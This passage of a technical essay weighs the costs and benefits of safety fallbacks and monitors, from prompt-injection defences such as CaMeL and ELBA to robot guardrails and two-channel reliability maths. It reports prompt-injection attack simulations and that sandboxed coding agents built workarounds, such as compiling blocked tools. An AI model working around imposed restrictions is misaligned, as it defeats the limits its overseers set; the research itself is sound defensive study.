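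Both papers present competing systems, and the test setup can affect the result. CaMeL writes its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format and that CaMeL's original evaluation added it. A test without it would understate CaMeL's performance.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with the paper's own system, ELBA, using four recent models on the 21 AgentDojo tasks that involve Slack. ELBA's agent writes programs in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden operations before they run. The agent can look at data before it writes the next program, but it loses privileges once it has read something untrusted. The table shows how many tasks each system completed.

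| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

CaMeL keeps its two models separate even without policies, so the policies caused the drop from 61 completed tasks to 20 across the four models. A more capable model can't complete a task if the policy forbids a step the task requires.

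Slack tasks are a hard case because they often involve acting on other people's messages. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 ordinary tasks. Both systems blocked 6 of the 21 Slack tasks and 6 of the 16 banking tasks, but none of the 20 travel tasks.

Current models also resist many attacks on their own. In Zhou and colleagues' standard tests, every model resisted every attack even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which planted instructions always took control of the part of ELBA that read them. In that simulation, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks on each model with policies, but only 425 to 621 without them, depending on the model. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. Accepting such a large loss makes most sense for users who expect attacks to improve or who could not tolerate a single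 successful attack.

More precise checks can reduce task completion less. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into verified checks on individual tool calls. These checks reduced ordinary task completion by 8.3 percentage points, or four of 48 test runs. Removing tools before each task began reduced it by 20.8 points, because it also removed tools that the task needed. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that rearranging a group of agents could recover only part of the performance lost to rules about where data may go.

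### What agents do after a block

Engineers can also restrict the computer that an agent works on. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. At the strictest level, the agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved internet addresses and change files only in a few folders.

The restrictions reduced success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

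The agents seldom gave up when the system blocked them. The share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling a tool they could not download. The agents learned about the limits only through error messages, so telling them in advance might have saved some of this effort.

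Engineers can predict on which tasks restrictions will lower an agent's success rate by running a known solution to each task under the restrictions. On tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. On tasks where that solution failed but another existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

#### Checking the whole plan first

Blocking an agent does less harm if it happens before the agent has started. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the complete plan before any tool runs. A program converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it shows that path to the language model, which revises the plan.

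This also allows rules about unfinished work. In a computer security example, an agent that opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it to a response team. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this rule because they check one tool call at a time. In a test the researchers designed to go beyond CaMeL's abilities, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

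Some facts are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in advance and left the rest to CaMeL's checks during the run, so the agent can still get stuck halfway.

### Written rules for a robot's plans

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which applies general written rules, such as "do not harm people", to a robot directed by a language model. A second language model, which is not given the user's request, turns the rules and the robot's current map into precise constraints, for example that the robot must not enter a certain area. An ordinary program then checks the proposed plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

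In simulated tests with requests designed to cause harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with or without RoboGuard, but these tasks, finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, hardly conflict with the rules. Each check used one model query and about 4,330 tokens.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. But a language model writes those constraints, and the failures came from constraints that were missing or wrong. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The method also needs an accurate map, since it can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

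### Which parts of the Simplex argument carry over

Separating the safety argument from the learned policy also works well for language-model agents. If a check depends only on the proposed action and on labels that the model can't change, engineers can replace the model without redoing the proof. This works for requirements that a program can test directly, such as a spending limit or a ban on changing certain files.

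The proof that the system can always be rescued does not apply to AgentSpec or CaMeL, because they check only whether an action is permitted, not whether the agent could safely stop after it. Permitted actions can also add up to a bad result, as when an agent makes 100 payments that are each just below the limit.

A robot can still have a conventional fallback for its physical movements, such as a verified controller that brakes for obstacles whatever the language model plans. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex layer of this kind.

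### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to supply the missing parts. It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

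Because the world model could be wrong, the proposal includes checks while the system runs. In a self-driving example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This resembles Simplex, except that a failed assumption triggers the switch, even if the car is far from the edge of the recoverable region.

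An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. An agent that negotiates with suppliers, for example, would need a model of people and markets. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

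(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37% when ε is 0.1%, but 99% when ε is 0.001%. Including ε avoids overstating the guarantee, but somebody still has to establish its value, which is very hard for an open-ended task.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only in a neural network's parameters, where nobody could check it. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability. Instead of predicting what people will do, they suggest requiring safety under every human behaviour in a broad set, though this would probably rule out many harmless actions.

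Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

The specification raises similar problems because "harm" has no exact definition, and a measurable substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help draft and criticise specifications. They also list narrow tasks that don't need a complex specification, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proposal is much more convincing for such tasks, where engineers can state exactly what the machine must never do, than for a general-purpose agent.

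## Calculating when a floor is worth its cost

A fallback pays for itself if the accidents it prevents would have cost more than the performance it gives up. The following model compares the two in dollars per hour of operation. It is a simplification for illustration, not an established formula:

net gain = r × c × s × L − u × g − m × k

The table explains the symbols and gives made-up values for a fleet of delivery robots.

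| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Dangerous events per hour under the learned policy | 1 in 10,000 |
| c | Share of these events that the monitor catches | 90% |
| s | Chance that the fallback then rescues the robot | 90% |
| L | Loss avoided by a rescue | 100,000 |
| u | Share of time under the fallback | 2% |
| g | Performance gap per hour under the fallback | 20 |
| m | Harmful needless interventions per hour | 0 |
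| k | Average harm from each one, apart from lost time | – |

The benefit is 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100,000 = 8.10 dollars an hour. The cost is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 dollars an hour, so the net gain is 7.70 dollars an hour. Over 10,000 hours, the fleet can expect one dangerous event. The fallback is active for 200 of those hours, which costs 4,000 dollars, and the benefit is 81,000 dollars.

As the learned policy gets safer, the fallback's benefit shrinks, but its cost may not. The two are equal when r is 0.40/81,000, or about one dangerous event in 200,000 hours. Below that rate, it would be better not to use this fallback.

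Needless interventions can change the result a lot. Suppose that once in 1,000 hours a robot stops for no reason and somebody runs into it, with an average harm of 5,000 dollars. That costs 5 dollars an hour and reduces the net gain to 2.70 dollars. The fallback is now worth its cost only if dangerous events happen more often than once in 15,000 hours, instead of once in 200,000.

The same figures help to set a monitor's threshold. In the earlier example of a learned danger critic, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 caught six more dangers and caused 44 more false alarms, or about seven per additional danger caught. Lowering it to 0.2 added 49 false alarms per additional danger caught. Catching a danger is worth 90,000 dollars here, because the fallback rescues the robot 90% of the time. If each false alarm cost 5,000 dollars, catching one more danger would justify up to 18 false alarms,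 so 0.5 would be the best of the three thresholds.

### What the model assumes

The model adds up averages, so it treats one loss of $1 million like ten losses of $100,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should give that loss extra weight. The model also leaves out the cost of building the fallback. At a net gain of $7.70 an hour, the fleet would need about 130,000 hours to recover a development cost of $1 million.

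This calculation assumes that the fallback affects performance only while it is active. If the robots have to drive more slowly all day to avoid triggering the monitor, and each earns one dollar an hour less as a result, that costs more than the 0.40 in the example. The calculation also leaves out any performance the policy lost by training with an override.

A rescue is meant to avoid the whole loss, but it can also make an accident worse, as the Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over did. Engineers should count such cases as negative amounts when they estimate the average value of a rescue.

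Finally, the model treats r and c as independent. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) simulated the testing of a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor, and found that making the controller safer through further training could make the monitor less effective, even to the point of making the car less safe overall. In the robot example, suppose training halves the dangerous events to one in 20,000 hours, but the remaining ones are harder to detect and the monitor catches only 50% of them. Events without a rescue then rise from 1.9 to 2.75 per 100,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to measure c again whenever they retrain the policy.

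A company that tracks only accidents will overestimate what a fallback is worth, because it ignores the cost of using the fallback. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) analyzes a system that hands all its remaining tasks to a fallback. If each failure costs 1, the handover lowers the total cost only when the fallback's cost per task is less than the drop in the failure rate. In one simulation, the system's failure rate had risen to 20% and the fallback's was 1%, so the limit was 0.19 per task. Using the fallback cut failures from about 220 to 41 per run. It lowered the total cost when the fallback cost 0.15 per task but raised it at 0.20, although the number of failures was the same in both cases.

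### Monitors that cost more than they saved

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar break-even point for two learned policies that control a simulated robot arm. When an alarm goes off, the attempt stops, the scene is reset and a new attempt begins. The paper measures costs in resets and assumes that the time a typical successful attempt takes is worth a tenth of a reset.

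One policy failed in 13.7% of attempts, always by timing out at step 220. Stopping a failing attempt at the very start would save about 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds about 1.24 resets, because the robot loses an attempt that would have succeeded and has to start again. Since about six attempts succeeded for every one that failed, even a detector that caught every failure at the very start would stop saving resets overall once its false-alarm rate reached about 3%.

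Real monitors did worse. One raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. It caught 88% of failures, but on average not until step 133, which lowered the break-even rate to 1%. Its false-alarm rate was set to 5% on validation data but reached 7.25% in the test. Using it added 0.08 resets per completed task.

None of the four kinds of monitor was shown to beat never intervening on the two main policies, although standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. One monitor slightly reduced costs on a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

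These failures only waste time, so the result doesn't carry over to accidents. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came before the damage. The same formula would then give a break-even false-alarm rate of about 11% for the monitor above, and the monitor would be worth using.

The researchers also tried responding to an alarm with a short scripted recovery instead of a reset. The arm pauses, sometimes lowers and releases the object, and pulls back before the policy continues. This cut the extra cost of the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13. Of 66 failed attempts by the first policy, 14 contained a moment from which continuing would probably have worked at least half the time. The scripted recovery raised that number to 33. But on the weakened policy it reduced the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failed attempts, so engineers can't assume that a recovery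 that helps one policy will help another.

Interventions can also disrupt language-model agents that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even predicting failures perfectly would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It also recommends giving each option the same number of attempts, since a second try may succeed by luck.

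To apply the model to their own system, engineers need separate figures for a monitor's benefits and drawbacks. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to an aircraft-landing vision system that made errors on about 20% of images. A combination of monitors rejected about half of the errors, with an availability loss of about 0.3. If that loss is also a share of images, the system lost roughly three usable images for every error the monitors caught.

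### How much evidence it takes to remove a fallback

The rate of dangerous events, r, is the hardest figure to establish because such events are rare. If r is constant, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. So after n hours without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on r is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credits it to Hanley.

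In the first robot example, the fallback is worth its cost only if the learned policy causes more than one dangerous event per 200,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the policy is at least that safe, the company needs 600,000 hours without a dangerous event, which would take 100 robots 600 days at ten hours a day. If one event occurs in n hours, the upper limit on the event rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 950,000 hours. Even a policy with a true rate of one event in a million hours has only a 55% chance of running 600,000 hours without one.

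These hours have to come from the same learned policy, so retraining it restarts the count. If the fallback stops a robot in front of a pedestrian, the accident record also doesn't show whether the learned policy would have stopped anyway. Engineers have to replay each intervention in a simulator to find out.

#### Keeping a floor out of ignorance

A fallback can be worth keeping even if the learned policy is probably safe enough without it. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that dangerous events happen once in a million hours and a 10% chance that they happen once in 10,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one in 92,000 hours. At that rate, the benefit of the fallback is $0.88 an hour, more than twice its cost of $0.40. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the 10% chance that the policy is dangerous.

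The company loses at most 0.40 an hour by keeping a fallback it doesn't need, but 7.70 by removing one it does need. This argument for keeping the fallback works only when the loss from keeping it is small. When needless stops are harmful, that loss is 5.40 an hour, and a 10% chance of danger no longer justifies keeping the fallback.

The case for the fallback weakens as the policy runs without an event. After about 10,000 such hours, the chance that the policy is dangerous has fallen from 10% to 4%, and the fallback only just breaks even. The figure is far below 600,000 hours because the engineers assumed that only two rates were possible. If the rate could also be, for example, one event in 50,000 hours, 10,000 hours without an event would do little to rule that out.

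The model should also use an expected rate rather than a 95% upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in decision calculations, and recommends using all the available information. If engineers start by treating all rates as equally plausible, the expected rate after n quiet hours is 1/n, and the fallback stops being worth its cost after 200,000 hours. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves that rate, which shortens the time to 100,000 hours. The company might reasonably use an expected rate when it bears the costs itself and require 600,000 hours when other people would bear the harm.

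The comparison can be simpler if the company already uses the hand-written controller and is deciding whether to add a learned policy. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) considers AI-generated work that must pass a check, with the old method handling whatever the check rejects. Under ideal assumptions, the combination does at least as well as the old method alone, however unreliable the AI is. The main assumptions are that all work that passes the check meets the requirement, and that the old method works as well on rejected cases as it would have without the AI.

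Testing can't practically show that a system meets the strictest reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to keep their probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. A simple second channel offers another way to support such claims.

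### When two probabilities can be multiplied

Suppose 1% of demands (occasions when a safety system has to act) are hard, and each of two systems fails on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each system then fails on one in 1,000 demands, and both fail together on one in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail together on only one in a million. Experiments with independently written programs have confirmed that failures tend to coincide.

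Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is valid. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

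Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B may be so simple that it never fails because of a design fault. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". They use two probabilities:

- p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand.
- p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

If B is perfect, the whole system can't fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system therefore fails at most when A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect tells nobody whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

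P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Hard demands no longer matter, because p_B is not a failure rate. It measures doubt about whether B has any fault at all.

#### What the multiplication assumes

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, and the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

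They consider it plausible that C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The probability of failure is then at most about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 would only lower the total to about 1 in 100,000, because C stays the same. Once the simple channel is good, engineers gain more from removing shared sensors and checking shared requirements than from improving either channel.

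A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids assuming that beliefs about the two channels are independent. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too. Multiplying the two bounds and adding the 5% and 10% doubts lets them be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

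This argument applies only to a fallback that meets strict conditions. The simple channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state on every demand, which a braking controller can't do if the monitor triggers it too late. A proof of correctness helps but doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. Even one failure in testing shows that the simple channel is imperfect. A learned danger critic is known to miss some dangers, so its p_B is 1 and the formula shows no benefit from using it. The break-even model suits it better because that model uses the share of dangers the critic catches.

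#### Needless activation

The second channel can also act when it shouldn't, and then the first channel can't make up for the mistake. Littlewood and Rushby include this in their formula for a complex system watched by a simple monitor:

risk per hour ≤ L₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + L₂ × (M₂ + N × P₂)

L₁ is the loss from a failure that the monitor doesn't detect, and F is the main system's failure rate. P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. L₂ is the loss from a needless alarm, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes such alarms, and N is the rate of those alarms if it does. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of undetected failures and needless alarms, respectively, caused by parts that the two channels share.

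With the robots' figures, F is one in 10,000 hours and L₁ is $100,000, so the risk without a monitor is $10 an hour. If P₁ is 1 in 1,000 and something can always take over safely after an alarm, the monitor reduces the risk to $0.01 an hour. A shared sensor that causes an undetected failure once in a million hours would add $0.10 an hour, ten times the risk that remains with the monitor.

No factor like F reduces the rate of needless alarms. When such alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest engineers may need to reduce P₂ to about one in a million. About one in a thousand can be enough if tests show N is also small.

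A monitor can also raise a false alarm while working as specified. In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Many Simplex monitors also raise false alarms while following their rules. Engineers have to measure how often this happens, because a proof that a monitor follows its rule doesn't show how often the rule is wrong.

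Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. This rule made the backup depend on the computers it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid needless warnings.

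### The price of limiting the worst case

The calculations so far require estimates of how often each part fails. Research on algorithms with predictions doesn't assume how reliable the learned part is. It compares an algorithm's cost with the lowest cost possible in hindsight, both when the prediction is right and in the worst case.

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. A simple hand-written rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. The skier then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no rule that uses neither randomness nor a prediction can guarantee a lower ratio.

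Now suppose a learned model predicts the length of the season. If b is 100, a skier who trusts the model completely buys on the first day when it predicts at least 100 days, and otherwise keeps renting. This is ideal when the prediction is right. But if the model predicts 60 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 paper, gives an algorithm that limits this loss using a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the model predicts at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, rounded up in both cases. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost when the prediction is right (consistency), and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost whatever happens (robustness).

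| λ | Buy on day, if the model predicts 100 days or more | Buy on day, if it predicts fewer | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ at 0.5 and a correct prediction of 150 days, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 instead of 100. If the season ends on day 50 instead, the skier still pays 149, which is 2.98 times the 50 that renting throughout would have cost. With λ at 1, the skier ignores the prediction and follows the hand-written rule.

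If the prediction is off by η days and the lowest possible cost is OPT, the ratio is also at most (1 + λ) + η/((1 − λ) × OPT), which rises with the error. With λ at 0.5 and OPT at 100, an error of 20 days raises this limit from 1.5 to 1.9.

Choosing the purchase day at random improves both guarantees on average. Consistency becomes λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), and robustness becomes (1 + 1/b)/(1 − e^(−(λ − 1/b))). With λ at 0.5 and b at 100, these are 1.27 and 2.61, compared with 1.5 and 3 without randomization. The original paper gave a slightly better robustness bound, which the 2024 version corrects.

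#### Why a better rule can't avoid the trade-off

Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that these trade-offs are the best possible when b is large. Their proof for rules without randomness is short, and they note that two earlier papers also contain the result.

Suppose the model predicts a very long season. To achieve a consistency of 1 + λ, the skier has to buy by about day λb, because renting any longer would cost too much if the prediction is right. Now suppose the season ends on the day of the purchase. The skier can't tell this season from a long one before then, so they still buy, and pay about λb + b in total. Renting throughout would have cost about λb, so the ratio is about 1 + 1/λ.

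*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a formula for the trade-off. An optimal algorithm with robustness r has a consistency of r/(r − 1), so limiting the worst-case ratio to 3 means a ratio of 1.5 with a perfect prediction. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves matching limits for a problem in which the advice recommends a choice instead of predicting a number, which is closer to a learned policy that proposes an action.

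The trade-off in this result applies when a decision is hard to reverse and the information that would settle it comes too late. A skier faces it because money already spent can't be recovered. Not every fallback has to give up this much. A Simplex monitor can let the learned policy act freely deep inside the recoverable region, because the fallback can still keep the system safe afterwards.

The theory leaves the choice of λ to the user, much as conservative exploration leaves open how much loss a company will tolerate. A rough estimate of the model's reliability is enough to choose. Suppose the prediction is right with probability q, and a wrong prediction always leads to the worst case. The limit on the average ratio is then

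q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 + 1/λ)

which is lowest when λ = √((1 − q)/q). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the best setting is 1/3, and the average ratio is at most 1.6. At 80%, the best setting is 0.5 and the limit is 1.8. If the model is right only half the time, the best setting is 1, and the skier should use the hand-written rule alone.
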